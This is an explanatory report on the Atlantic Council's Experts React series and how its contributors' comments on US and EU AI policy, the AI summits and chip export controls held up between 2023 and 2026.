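# Experts React: the Atlantic Council's rapid-reaction series and its coverage of AI policy

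## What is Experts React, and how is an edition put together?

Experts React is a series of articles in which the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, collects short reactions to a news event from its staff and others who hold posts there. Each article, or edition, covers a single event and is published within hours or days of it. An edition opens with a brief introduction, followed by signed comments from individual contributors, each under a headline that states the contributor's main point. Most editions cover wars, elections or summits. A few cover artificial intelligence (AI), often because a US president has just announced a policy on it.

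### The Council and its blog

The Council has its roots in efforts to build public support for NATO. After the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, citizens' groups formed in the member countries for this purpose, and in 1954 they created an international association. The Atlantic Council's *Since 1961* dates the American organization to 1961 and lists the former secretaries of state Dean Acheson and Christian Herter among its founders. It gives the Council's mission as advancing constructive US leadership "alongside friends and allies". The Atlantic Council's *Our mission and values* adds that its papers, ideas and networks are meant to shape "policy choices and strategies".

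Contributors come from the Atlantic Council's programs and centers. The Council's website listed seventeen of these in November 2026. Some, such as the Europe Center and the Global China Hub, cover a part of the world, and others cover a subject. The important ones for AI are the GeoTech Center, which works on technology and geopolitics, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which is best known for tracing disinformation online. A center's experts include staff and nonresident fellows, who generally have their main jobs elsewhere.

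Until December 2025, the series appeared on New Atlanticist, which the Atlantic Council described as its public policy blog, with expert analysis for a broad readership. The newest entry on the blog's page is from 10 December, and by 16 December the Atlantic Council was publishing under a new heading, Dispatches. *Welcome to Dispatches* called this the "new flagship section" and promised reports on global policy "by the experts shaping it". Editions since then carry the Dispatches heading, so a search of New Atlanticist alone will miss everything from 2026.

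### From Kyrgyzstan to Dispatches

The Atlantic Council used this format before it adopted the name "Experts react." In October 2020, after protesters in Kyrgyzstan took over government buildings amid charges of vote rigging, its Eurasia Center put several experts' responses into one New Atlanticist post with an ordinary headline. The Council had begun using the name by 11 May 2021, when its South Asia Center gathered views on a meeting between EU and Indian leaders.

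The Atlantic Council sometimes publishes editions in pairs, the first on an event and the second on how allies and others are reacting. On 15 August 2021, the day the Taliban took Kabul, it published an edition on what might come next, and three days later another on what the fall of Afghanistan meant for Europe. The next month it covered AUKUS, the pact under which the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. An edition on 15 September discussed the deal itself, and one on 21 September discussed the damage to relations with European allies. The Maxwell School at Syracuse University announced that one of its professors was among the experts in the later edition. After the American and Israeli attack on Iran of 28 February 2026, the Atlantic Council followed its first edition with another on 3 March about reactions in Europe, Asia and Latin America.

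The Atlantic Council has never applied the label very strictly. Its *Experts react* archive for 2022 includes tributes to Queen Elizabeth II and Madeleine Albright, which are reactions only in a loose sense. The archive also includes an August 2023 multi-expert piece on the expansion of BRICS, the group of emerging economies, though its headline lacks the words "Experts react". As of late November 2026, the Council's newest group pieces, on the failed COP31 climate talks and on Iran, also lack the label. The collective byline, "By Atlantic Council experts", is a better, though imperfect, sign of the format than the headline.

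Editions can also change after publication. The Atlantic Council's *Experts react* landing page advertises "continually updated expert analysis", and the edition on Kabul (2021) has a note that it was updated on 17 December, four months after the event. The note gives no details of the changes, so a passage quoted from the edition may not reflect what an expert thought on the day.

### One edition taken apart

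On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. The Atlantic Council published an edition of Experts React the same day, under its usual collective byline.

The Atlantic Council's *Experts react* edition on the order opens with an unsigned one-paragraph introduction. It cites Alan Turing's 1950 question about whether machines can think, explains in a sentence what the order is for, and jokingly calls the Council's experts its own "thinking machines". Below it is a list of eleven links, one for each comment, with the contributor's name and headline. The headlines alone give some idea of the range of opinion. One refers to "a bold, comprehensive vision", while another calls the order "the equivalent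 of vaporware", a software term for a product that a company announces but never ships.

The comments follow in the order of the list. Each ends with a line identifying the contributor, sometimes including earlier government posts. The comments vary a lot in length. Lloyd Whitman, the GeoTech Center's senior director, wrote about 120 words, and Carole House, a nonresident senior fellow at the GeoEconomics Center, wrote about 600. House's comment is the last, followed only by some suggestions for further reading, and the edition has no summary that draws the eleven comments together.

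Five of the eleven contributors came from the Digital Forensic Research Lab, including one from the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, which was then part of the lab. Three came from the GeoTech Center, and another sat on its commission. The Europe Center and the GeoEconomics Center supplied one each. People tied to the technology desks therefore wrote nine of the eleven comments. Only five contributors were clearly Council staff. The others held fellowships or the commission seat, and several of them also had jobs at companies or universities.

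This arrangement mainly gives the reader speed and range. Within hours of the order's release, a Europe specialist had compared it with the EU AI Act, the European Union's law regulating AI by level of risk, which was then in its last negotiations. Another contributor discussed how agencies might test AI models, and another discussed visas for AI workers. One author would probably have struggled to cover all of that well by the evening. Speed mattered particularly that week because the first of the AI summits, a series of international government meetings on AI, was about to open at Bletchley Park in England. Three of the eleven contributors discussed the order in relation to that meeting.

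Contributors can also disagree openly, since nobody has to sign anybody else's text. Ramayya Krishnan, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Council's GeoTech Commission, called the order's safety commitments the strongest he had seen anywhere. Steven Tiell, a nonresident senior fellow, wrote the vaporware comment. An institutional statement would probably have had to take a position between the two.

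But the contributors don't respond to each other, even when they disagree. Tiell wrote that the order contained no mention of transparency or explainability, and in the next comment House wrote that it prioritized efforts on transparency. Those claims can't both be right as they stand, and checking the order would have settled the matter in a few minutes. Neither contributor quotes the order on this point, and no editor's note addresses the contradiction. The edition has no footnotes, which might have helped. Several contributors do name earlier documents, such as the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, so a determined reader can trace some of their sources.

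The edition also contains no Council position. Each view belongs to the person who signed it, so it would be wrong to cite either Krishnan or Tiell for "the Atlantic Council's view" of Biden's order.

### How much of the series is about AI

Little of Experts React is about AI. Eight pages of its archive, from various points between September 2021 and August 2026, list 76 different entries. Three of these are devoted to AI, while roughly fifteen cover elections and changes of government.

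| Dates of first and last entry | Entries | Devoted to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2021 – 27 February 2022 | 10 | 0 |
| 24 March – 21 September 2022 | 10 | 0 |
| 26 May – 24 August 2023 | 16 | 0 |
| 12 July – 18 September 2024 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 May – 23 July 2025 | 10 | 1 |
| 15 August – 5 December 2025 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 January – 19 August 2026 | 10 | 2 |

The 2025 entry is the Atlantic Council's edition on the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy plan of 23 July. The two 2026 entries are a January set of forecasts about AI and geopolitics, and a June edition on an AI executive order that President Donald Trump had just signed.

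A few others mention AI or technology in their titles. In May 2023, the Atlantic Council's preview of a meeting between EU and US officials named AI in its headline, alongside China and green energy. Among the ten newest entries the Atlantic Council listed at the end of December 2025, the closest to AI policy is an edition with "technology" in its title, about the October meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The series had no similar edition in the summer of 2024, when much of its coverage was about Venezuela's disputed election and Israel's conflicts with Hamas and Hezbollah.

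This count is rough. It omits the edition on Biden's AI order, which falls in the gap between August 2023 and July 2024. The landing page also lacks the Iran edition of 3 March 2026, and the list for late 2025 includes an article under a single author's name. Three AI entries are too few to establish a rise in coverage, even though all of them date from July 2025 or later, and the Biden edition shows that the series covered AI before then.

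The Council publishes much of its work on AI in other forms, so a low share does not mean that it neglects the subject. Individual authors write about AI on the same pages. Konstantinos Komaitis wrote in December 2025 about the G20's plans for governing it, and Lize de Kruijf wrote in November 2026 about the fight over chip export controls, which bar or require licenses for sales abroad of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Atlantic Council's annual report for 2025/2026 also lists the launch of a GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence among the year's highlights.

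### Fast Thinking, and other people's "Experts React"

The entry for "owning the news cycle" in the same list of highlights names two easily confused products, Experts React and Fast Thinking. Fast Thinking is the Council's other quick-response format, sent by email. Staff summarize the event and quote a few experts in one short, continuous text.

The Council covered the fall of Kabul in both formats on the same day, which makes them easy to compare. The Atlantic Council's *FAST THINKING* (2021) opens with "JUST IN" and a brisk account of the Taliban's advance, and its byline is "By Atlantic Council", without the word "experts". The format was looser then than the definition suggests. The Fast Thinking item on India and Pakistan three days later was a recorded conversation between two people. Fast Thinking is still running, and in November 2026 the Council used it to cover Jensen Huang's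 exit from the chip company Nvidia, so it is worth checking for AI news that never got an edition of Experts React.

Other organizations use the same title. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, publishes its own "Experts React" articles, and so does Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Just Security's *Experts React* (2023) is easily confused with the Council's edition because it covers the same Biden order, but it is unconnected and came out a week later, on 6 November. Just Security's editors handled updates more carefully than the Council did with Kabul. They marked each later addition in red as "New", so readers can distinguish it from the original reactions.

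The format is common among think tanks. On the day of the order, the Center for a New American Security released its own set of signed expert quotes, titled "CNAS Responds" (CNAS, 2023). The quotes appear below a note that all of them "may be used with attribution", with an email address for arranging interviews, so the intended readers fairly clearly included reporters on deadline.

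## What did contributors say about government AI rules and plans, and how has it held up?

The Atlantic Council has collected comments on four major government actions on AI: Biden's executive order in October 2023, the EU AI Act that December, the AI Action Plan in July 2025, and another US executive order in June 2026. The contributors were better at finding weak points in policies than at predicting what direction governments would take.

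### Biden's order, October 2023

Most of the eleven contributors to the Atlantic Council's *What does Biden’s new executive order mean for the future of AI?* welcomed the order. They disagreed mainly about how much of it would take effect without Congress.

Maia Hamin of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative made the most technical case for optimism, based on two provisions. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, to develop standards for red-teaming, which means testing an AI model by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. He also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defense, to make developers of the most powerful models hand over their own red-teaming results.

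Neither provision would do much alone, because a company that has to report test results can still pick easy tests, and companies can ignore a good standard that has no law behind it. Hamin thought that together they could become something like a system of pre-release testing, without action from Congress. It would have been limited, because Biden gave officials the right to see the results but no power to block a release.

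Lloyd Whitman of the GeoTech Center was more doubtful. Agencies can act only within their existing powers and budgets, and much of the order's effect depended on later rules. Those rules take time and can end up in court, and Whitman warned that a future administration could revoke them. Frances Burwell of the Europe Center wrote that the order and the EU AI Act had remarkably similar aims, but that the Europeans were writing a law with large fines, while Biden was relying on the government's influence as a customer.

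Steven Tiell's "vaporware" comment was the harshest. Biden's order did address transparency, explainability, notice and recourse, all of which Tiell said were missing. In section 8, Biden encouraged independent regulators to clarify what they expect on the transparency of AI models and companies' ability to explain how they use them. In section 10, he told the White House budget office to set minimum practices for federal agencies, including notice that AI is in use and remedies for people it has harmed.

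Carole House was right that the order addresses transparency, but "prioritizes" overstates it, since Biden only encouraged regulators to look at the issue. Tiell may have been mistaken because the White House released a summary before the full text that day, but the underlying point was better. The 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* described protections for the public against automated systems in general, while the order's clearest provisions on notice and remedies covered only the government's own use.

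Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Government Technology reported that this had been widely expected. Three days later he told agencies to review the work they had done under it, according to *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* from the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank. Whitman's warning held for the order and for much of what agencies had built on it. Newton Campbell, a nonresident fellow, had expected court challenges, but Trump revoked the order before any judge struck it down.

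Hamin's plan was only partly carried out. NIST published draft guidance on managing the risks of powerful models, but the Commerce Department didn't propose its rule requiring regular reporting until September 2024 and hadn't finalized it when Trump took office.

The order was only partly vaporware. Agencies carried out much of it in the fifteen months it lasted, and some of that work survived. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced the Biden-era rules on agencies' own use of AI, but it kept requirements for testing, impact assessments and human review in high-impact cases. Graham Brookie, who ran the Digital Forensic Research Lab, wrote in 2023 that the rules for the government itself stood out more than those for industry, and that view has held up well.

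Trisha Ray of the GeoTech Center had some hope that a promised memorandum on AI and national security would send a signal to democratic allies. Biden issued it in October 2024. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a replacement policy that speeds up AI adoption in the security agencies and revokes certain Biden-era restrictions, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

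### The EU AI Act, December 2023

European negotiators reached a political deal on the Act on Friday 8 December 2023, and the Atlantic Council's *The EU made a deal on AI rules* followed within days, before the final text was public. Rose Jackson, who directed the Council's Democracy + Tech Initiative, wrote that readers would "be wise to view definitive takes with a bit of skepticism". Brookie gave a similar warning. Jackson's advice is the best in the edition, but her comment is missing from the list of links at the top, so readers who navigate by the list will skip it.

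Burwell was the most enthusiastic of the seven contributors. The deal banned some uses of AI, including the kind of social scoring China has tried to develop. For "high risk" uses, such as managing workers or controlling borders, developers would have to give details of how their systems were trained and offer people a way to appeal. Burwell saw the deal as a marker for how democracies should handle AI, and wrote that the United States and the EU were "headed in the same direction".

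The sharpest disagreement was over exemptions for the police. Konstantinos Komaitis, a nonresident fellow, thought the exemptions could allow mass surveillance. Negotiators meant to ban emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but the police might still use it. There were also exemptions for sorting people by biometric data and for national security. Komaitis cited a letter in which seventy civil society groups and thirty-four experts urged governments not to trade away citizens' rights.

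Kenneth Propp, a former legal counselor at the US mission to the EU, saw the same bargain as an ordinary compromise. Civil libertarians in the European Parliament feared constant surveillance, while national governments wanted live facial recognition at risky public events such as the 2024 Paris Olympics. The compromise allowed the technology in public places for a few purposes, such as finding crime victims, preventing terrorist attacks and searching for suspects in the most serious crimes. Propp noted that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had originally proposed a similar list.

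The final text, published in July 2024, largely matches both Propp's and Komaitis's descriptions of the deal. Police may use live facial recognition in public for those purposes, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The emotion-recognition ban covers only workplaces and schools, and systems used only for national security fall outside the Act. They disagreed about how far to trust governments with the exceptions, which the text can't settle.

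Ray focused on the chance that the deal would bring the world's first environmental rules for AI. The final version requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy use, but broader environmental commitments are mostly voluntary.

Nicole Lawler, then a program assistant at the Europe Center, asked whether anyone would enforce the law. France, Germany and Italy had lobbied to drop the obligations on foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT, because they feared for their own startups. Lawler thought such governments might later protect their companies by enforcing the law weakly. The EU's data protection law was a precedent, since millions of smaller firms reportedly still didn't comply years after it took effect. Lawler also doubted that the EU budget would cover enough staff for a new AI office.

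The office did have more than a hundred staff by 2025, but many national governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the 2026 amendments postponed the main high-risk rules by more than a year.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
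| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawler correctly identified the pressure from Europe's worry about its competitiveness, but expected it to lead to lax enforcement by national governments. Instead, the EU postponed the duties for everyone. Komaitis had pointed out that the technical standards still needed work, and late standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for the delay.

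The edition was less accurate on dates. Jackson wrote that the Act wouldn't come into force for another two years, but it came into force on 1 August 2024, with most duties applying later. Burwell's claim about a shared direction held for about thirteen months, until Trump revoked the American policy in the comparison.

### The AI Action Plan, July 2025

The Atlantic Council published its next AI edition on 23 July 2025, the same day as Trump's AI Action Plan. Its headline, after the usual label, is *What Trump’s new AI Action Plan means for tech, energy, the economy, and more*. The list of links again omits one comment, this time a joint one by Ananya Kumar and Nitansha Bansal.

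Brookie, by then the Council's vice president for technology programs, saw more continuity than the rhetoric suggested. In his view, Trump's first administration, Biden's administration and the new plan all favored investment in infrastructure, chip manufacturing and talent to stay ahead of foreign rivals, but the plan broke with Biden on "governance and guardrails". Trey Herr of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative likewise observed that parts of the plan were Biden policies under new names.

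Herr objected mainly to the idea of a race and, like the plan's critics elsewhere, asked what the United States was racing toward. He compared it to the contest between Britain and Germany to build ever larger battleships before the First World War. New designs kept costing more than expected, but stopping to test them meant letting the other side take the lead. Industry helped drive that competition, which drifted away from what either country needed for its security. Herr argued that if nobody defines the goal, it will be hard to know when the United States has won or whether winning was worth it. Kumar and Bansal also found no common way to measure who is winning, but they were more comfortable with the contest and praised the plan's attention to allies.

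The contributors criticized the plan most often over its approach to allies. It proposed to export the "full stack" of American AI, from chips and data centers to models and applications, as a package. Ray pointed out that US export controls would limit what the country could offer. Raul Brens, the GeoTech Center's director, described the approach as "buy American, trust American" and thought it would sound hollow in countries that had written their own AI rules. Mark Scott of the Digital Forensic Research Lab saw plenty of agreement between Washington and Brussels on cutting red tape and funding research, but he expected trouble when the administration took its "Make America Great Again" approach abroad.

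Esteban Ponce de León, also of the lab, wrote about competition among the companies. Better models attract more users, whose data can help improve the next models, so a few firms may pull ahead. Ponce de León thought this might help safety, because a leading company that adopts strict testing can push its competitors to match it. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". But under the same pressure, companies may be tempted to tune their models to benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, without improving them much otherwise. Competition also comes from open models, which others can download and adapt. Chinese ones were gaining users worldwide, and a company that gives its model away may shape standards that a closed competitor can't.

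The administration moved quickly on parts of the plan. CSET, Georgetown University's technology-policy center, noted that Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, on data-center permits, AI exports and "woke" AI. On 21 October 2025 the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program, as Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership* reported. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, says the export initiative was "largely overlooked" when the plan came out. To the edition's credit, at least four of the Council's contributors discussed it on the first day.

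Brookie had ended with three questions about carrying out the plan, and by mid-2026 there was evidence on each:

- **Would the government have enough expertise after its budget and staff cuts?** It looks doubtful. German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency at 2,200 staff, down from 3,400. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced models, had between 20 and 30 full-time employees.
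- **How would the administration reward or punish states according to their policies?** In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats as the background to the June 2026 order. It threatened some states with lawsuits and the loss of certain broadband money.
- **Would Washington work with allies on norms, as well as selling to them?** Mostly it sold. A June 2026 piece by the Atlantic Council found that the administration's international attention had gone primarily to exports.

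The same piece describes one concession to partner countries, a "national champions" initiative to bring their leading AI companies into the program. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced it at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. The initiative partly addresses Brens's objection, although the package is still American.

### The order of June 2026

The guardrails that Brookie had found missing returned in a modest form after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden software flaws on its own, in April 2026. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. The tech industry and others in the White House objected. Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he had concerns about an earlier version, then signed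 an order less than two weeks later, on 2 June, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) came out the next day. Its headline doesn't include "Experts react", which the Council had still used in February for the attack on Iran, but it has ten signed comments in the usual layout and is effectively an edition of the series. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, the senior director of the Council's technology programs, wrote the opening comment.

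Under the order, companies can voluntarily submit their most advanced models for a government security review before release, and the National Security Agency runs a classified process to measure those models' cyber capabilities. The edition's introduction says officials have thirty days before a model's public release. CFR's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes the window more precisely as up to thirty days before release to "other trusted partners". Companies sometimes share a model with selected partners well before releasing it to the public, so the government may get access earlier than the introduction implies.

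This is roughly half of what Hamin described in 2023. The government again wants to test powerful models before release, and it now has a dedicated process for the cyber risks that Hamin had hoped NIST would cover. Two and a half years before Mythos, Hamin had also wondered how officials would manage the dangers of AI built to find software flaws. But developers are no longer required to take part, which deBlanc-Knowles named as a problem because a developer in a hurry could skip the review. She also worried that companies can't prepare for classified tests and won't know whether to deal with the new process or the existing center at NIST.

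Other contributors found similar practical gaps. Brens observed that Washington took about sixty days to organize a response to Mythos, which makes a thirty-day window look short. Safa Shahwan Edwards, who directs the Council's Capacity Building Initiative, noted that local governments and utilities would get access to new tools without the training to use them. Sara Ann Brackett of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative couldn't see why the Treasury should run a new clearinghouse for software flaws when two agencies already duplicated each other's work and the national database had a huge backlog.

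Tiell also contributed again and was less critical than in 2023. He wrote that the order "moves the ball" but lets security agencies define which models it covers through a classified process, so hospitals and local governments would have to act on assessments they can't verify. Kit Conklin, another nonresident senior fellow, viewed the order more favorably, calling voluntary review far better than licensing and praising the order for keeping American AI "ahead of Beijing". Nearly a year after Herr's question, the AI race still had no stated end point.

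DeBlanc-Knowles had listed clear expectations for companies among the order's benefits, but soon afterwards, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed an export control, which AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* counts as part of an "ad hoc licensing regime". The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban" that week on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's newest Mythos model. DeBlanc-Knowles had worried about a company rushing ahead of the government, but in this case the government acted abruptly against Anthropic. Ray's older point about exports also looks stronger, since Washington was now withholding a leading American model from the foreign customers it wanted to win.

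By the end of July, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) had warned American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products with little notice. Whitman and several others in the first edition had asked for legislation in 2023. The evidence is also mixed on Ponce de León's hope that companies would pull each other toward safety. Will LaRivee, a resident fellow at the GeoTech Center, noted in June that Anthropic and OpenAI already ran their own safety tests, so the order partly formalized what they were doing. But when the industry reached a voluntary accord that autumn, the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

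## What did the Council's experts say about AI summits, chip controls and competition with China?

Most of what the Council's experts wrote about AI summits and chip controls appeared outside Experts React. Searches by name found no edition on the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi, and none on chip controls alone. The closest were two editions on meetings between the American and Chinese presidents, in November 2023 and October 2025.

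| Event | Date | Main form of the Council's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit | November 2023 | Two articles, each by two authors |
| Biden–Xi meeting in California | November 2023 | Experts React edition |
| DeepSeek's R1 model | January 2025 | Two single-author articles |
| Paris summit | February 2025 | Two single-author articles |
| Trump–Xi meeting in Busan | October 2025 | Experts React edition and Fast Thinking |
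| Approval of H200 chip sales to China | December 2025 | Single-author article |
| New Delhi summit | February 2026 | Articles, an event and a tracking page |
| Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing | May 2026 | Fast Thinking |

### The AI summits

After the Bletchley summit of 1–2 November 2023, the Council published two ordinary articles on New Atlanticist.

The first article, *Dispatch from Bletchley Park* (Andrijanič and Lawler, 2023), came out the day after the summit closed and focused mainly on cooperation between the United States and Europe. Governments on both sides said they wanted "risk-based" rules for AI but meant different things by the term. American and EU officials had already agreed on sixty-five shared definitions through their joint Trade and Technology Council, and Andrijanič and Lawler recommended that other allies build on that work. They also questioned the summit's focus on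 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and asked for later summits to cover disinformation and biased algorithms too. They suggested that a country in the Global South host one, since governments there tended to see AI as a chance for growth and would want more than rules written elsewhere.

The second article, published on 9 November, was more about China. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, as had the EU. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, noted that a Chinese vice minister had joined the closed meeting of government leaders on the second day, though nobody acknowledged it publicly at the time. They thought this was necessary, given China's position in AI development and the spread of its technology outside the Western democracies.

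Hall and Ray were less happy with the rest of the guest list. Apart from the government delegations, it leaned heavily towards American and European research institutions, many of them with funding from big technology companies. These participants learned they had places a month or less before the summit, and a British visa took about three weeks on average. Hall and Ray also thought the companies had helped to push the agenda towards catastrophic risks. Twenty-seven governments can agree fairly easily that a distant danger is bad, but they already disagree about copyright and election disinformation.

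That explanation is probably partly right, but the risks from frontier models turned out to be less distant than the article implied. The declaration had named cybersecurity as a particular concern, and Anthropic's Mythos model showed in April 2026 that the concern was justified. Both articles supported keeping frontier risks on the agenda but treated other harms as more pressing.

By the Paris summit of February 2025, the agenda had moved a long way from safety toward innovation and competition, as Mark Scott of the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) described in the lab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). French President Emmanuel Macron promised that Europe would simplify its rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion of public money for AI infrastructure, and companies promised another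 €150 billion over five years. The final statement still mentioned safety, but the United States and Britain didn't sign it.

Trisha Ray, writing alone, agreed that the Bletchley consensus had broken down but was more hopeful about what might replace it. India and France co-chaired the summit. France had invited ninety countries, and the closing statement had sixty signatories, including the African Union. Macron launched Current AI, a $400 million project to support public-interest AI. Ray saw a group of countries trying to depend less on the main AI powers, and warned that any government that stayed out risked isolating itself.

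The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the series hosted by a Global South country, as Andrijanič and Lawler had suggested. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* counted delegations from more than a hundred countries. Scott's reading of Paris held up well, since the organizing idea shifted from safety to adoption and development, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

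Ray's warning has proved less accurate, at least for the United States, which endorsed the Delhi Declaration after rejecting the Paris one. Brookings took this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. Endorsing the declaration required few concessions from the United States, whose officials also used the summit to promote American chips, cloud services and models.

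In January, the Atlantic Council hosted an official pre-summit event for the New Delhi summit on training people to work with AI. A week later, Ray wrote in *How India's AI talent playbook can provide a blueprint* that the summit's success would depend on both its declarations and the cooperation that continued after February.

### Chip controls before Busan

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department first restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Training a large model takes thousands of these chips running together for weeks or months, so a country that can't buy them should fall behind in both military and commercial uses. Nvidia, the main supplier, responded by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. The Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2023 and again on 2 December 2024. CSIS's *Understanding the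 Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the second update added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

Experts React seems to have missed the first chip controls. The Atlantic Council listed an article on Taiwan's chip industry four days after the rules came out and an Experts React edition on the Chinese Communist Party's congress six days after that, but no edition on the rules themselves. It covered the controls more fully months later in a report, *US China Semiconductor Standoff* (2023), which warned that they could change the strategies and fortunes of chip companies in China, Taiwan and South Korea.

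The Atlantic Council's archive entries for September 2021 to February 2022, March to September 2022, June to August 2023 and August to December 2025 also include no edition on chip controls alone. Those periods don't cover the October 2023 and December 2024 updates to the controls, so an edition on either could exist. CNAS, another think tank, published signed reactions from its experts on the day of the 2023 update.

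On 9 August 2023, within the archive dates, Biden issued a related order limiting American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. The Atlantic Council's group pieces that month were about a coup in Niger, a summit at Camp David, the death of the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and the expansion of BRICS.

The edition on Biden's meeting with Xi in November 2023 briefly discussed chips. Dexter Tiff Roberts, a former China correspondent, observed that Xi had come to California and made concessions even though Washington wasn't reversing its controls, and attributed this to China's weak economy. Hung Tran, a nonresident senior fellow, wrote that Beijing wanted an end to American "high-tech containment".

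The Atlantic Council's contributors gave the meeting more credit on AI safety than the edition's introduction did. Colleen Cottle of the Global China Hub counted coordination on AI risks among the meeting's three main results, and the least expected, while the introduction named only a military hotline and work against fentanyl. Cottle was right to include AI, because the two governments held talks on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This progress was modest and did not address chips.

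In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several core tasks, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy Nvidia's H100 chip, and DeepSeek seems to have trained R1 mostly on a weaker version, the H800. DeepSeek made up for part of the difference by using the connections between chips more efficiently. Many people asked whether the export controls had failed.

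Thibaut (2025), in *What DeepSeek's breakthrough says (and doesn't say) about the 'AI race'*, thought it was too early to judge the chip controls. Huawei had caused a similar shock in 2023 with a phone containing an unexpectedly advanced chip, but its success owed a lot to Dutch chipmaking machines that Chinese firms had stockpiled before the restrictions. Similarly, Chinese data centers were still running tens of thousands of AI chips from before the controls. Thibaut expected the real effect to show in a couple of years, when those chips needed replacing.

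Jessie Yin of the GeoEconomics Center was less patient in the Atlantic Council's *Is DeepSeek a proof of concept?*, published a day later. Yin looked at how China produces companies like DeepSeek. China's spending on research and development grew by 126 percent from 2016 to 2024, and the state paid for a much larger share of it than in the United States. DeepSeek itself hired mostly from Chinese universities and hadn't received extensive direct support from the government. Yin concluded that restricting China's access to materials and markets may not be enough.

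Both could be right, because controls can slow a country down without stopping it. Thibaut's forecast is now hard to test, since Washington agreed to sell China much better chips before the two years were up. Separately, Thibaut argued that treating computing power as the key to an "AI race" helps companies claim that any regulation at home will hand victory to China. Trey Herr made a similar complaint about the race six months later, in the edition on the AI Action Plan.

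### Ten comments on Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed on a one-year trade truce. Washington lowered tariffs and postponed a rule that would have extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies already on its lists. Beijing suspended new export controls on rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) and promised to buy American soybeans.

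The Atlantic Council published its edition the same day. Most of the ten comments are about trade, rare earths, Taiwan or energy, and only four discuss AI or advanced chips. In the rush, Melanie Hart of the Global China Hub wrongly places the meeting in Beijing.

Josh Lipsky, who runs the GeoEconomics Center, reported that controls on high-end chips had not been loosened, "at least at this point". Rumors of a change had alarmed Washington and several allied capitals the day before, because better chips could greatly strengthen Chinese AI. Roberts was more suspicious about the same meeting. Trump had said that Chinese officials would talk to Nvidia and that Washington would only act as a "referee". Roberts took this as a hint that the controls might loosen further, and called that prospect a huge win for Beijing.

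Jeremy Mark, a nonresident senior fellow at the GeoEconomics Center, saw advanced chips as the United States' best leverage with China, which had just shown how badly American industry needed its rare earths. He warned that this leverage could weaken quickly, because Nvidia was lobbying for looser controls and Chinese chipmakers were improving fast.

Kit Conklin described the deal as a cease-fire in "supply chain warfare". Conklin expected both sides to bring back targeted restrictions, because China still dominated rare-earth refining and the United States would keep protecting its critical technologies.

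Tressa Guenov, a former Pentagon official, used the meeting to raise Chinese espionage, which had received little attention in public accounts of it. Guenov cited the Salt Typhoon breaches of telecommunications networks and wrote that rapid progress in AI raised the stakes, but didn't explain how. An example came within weeks, in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate most of a hacking campaign against about thirty organizations.

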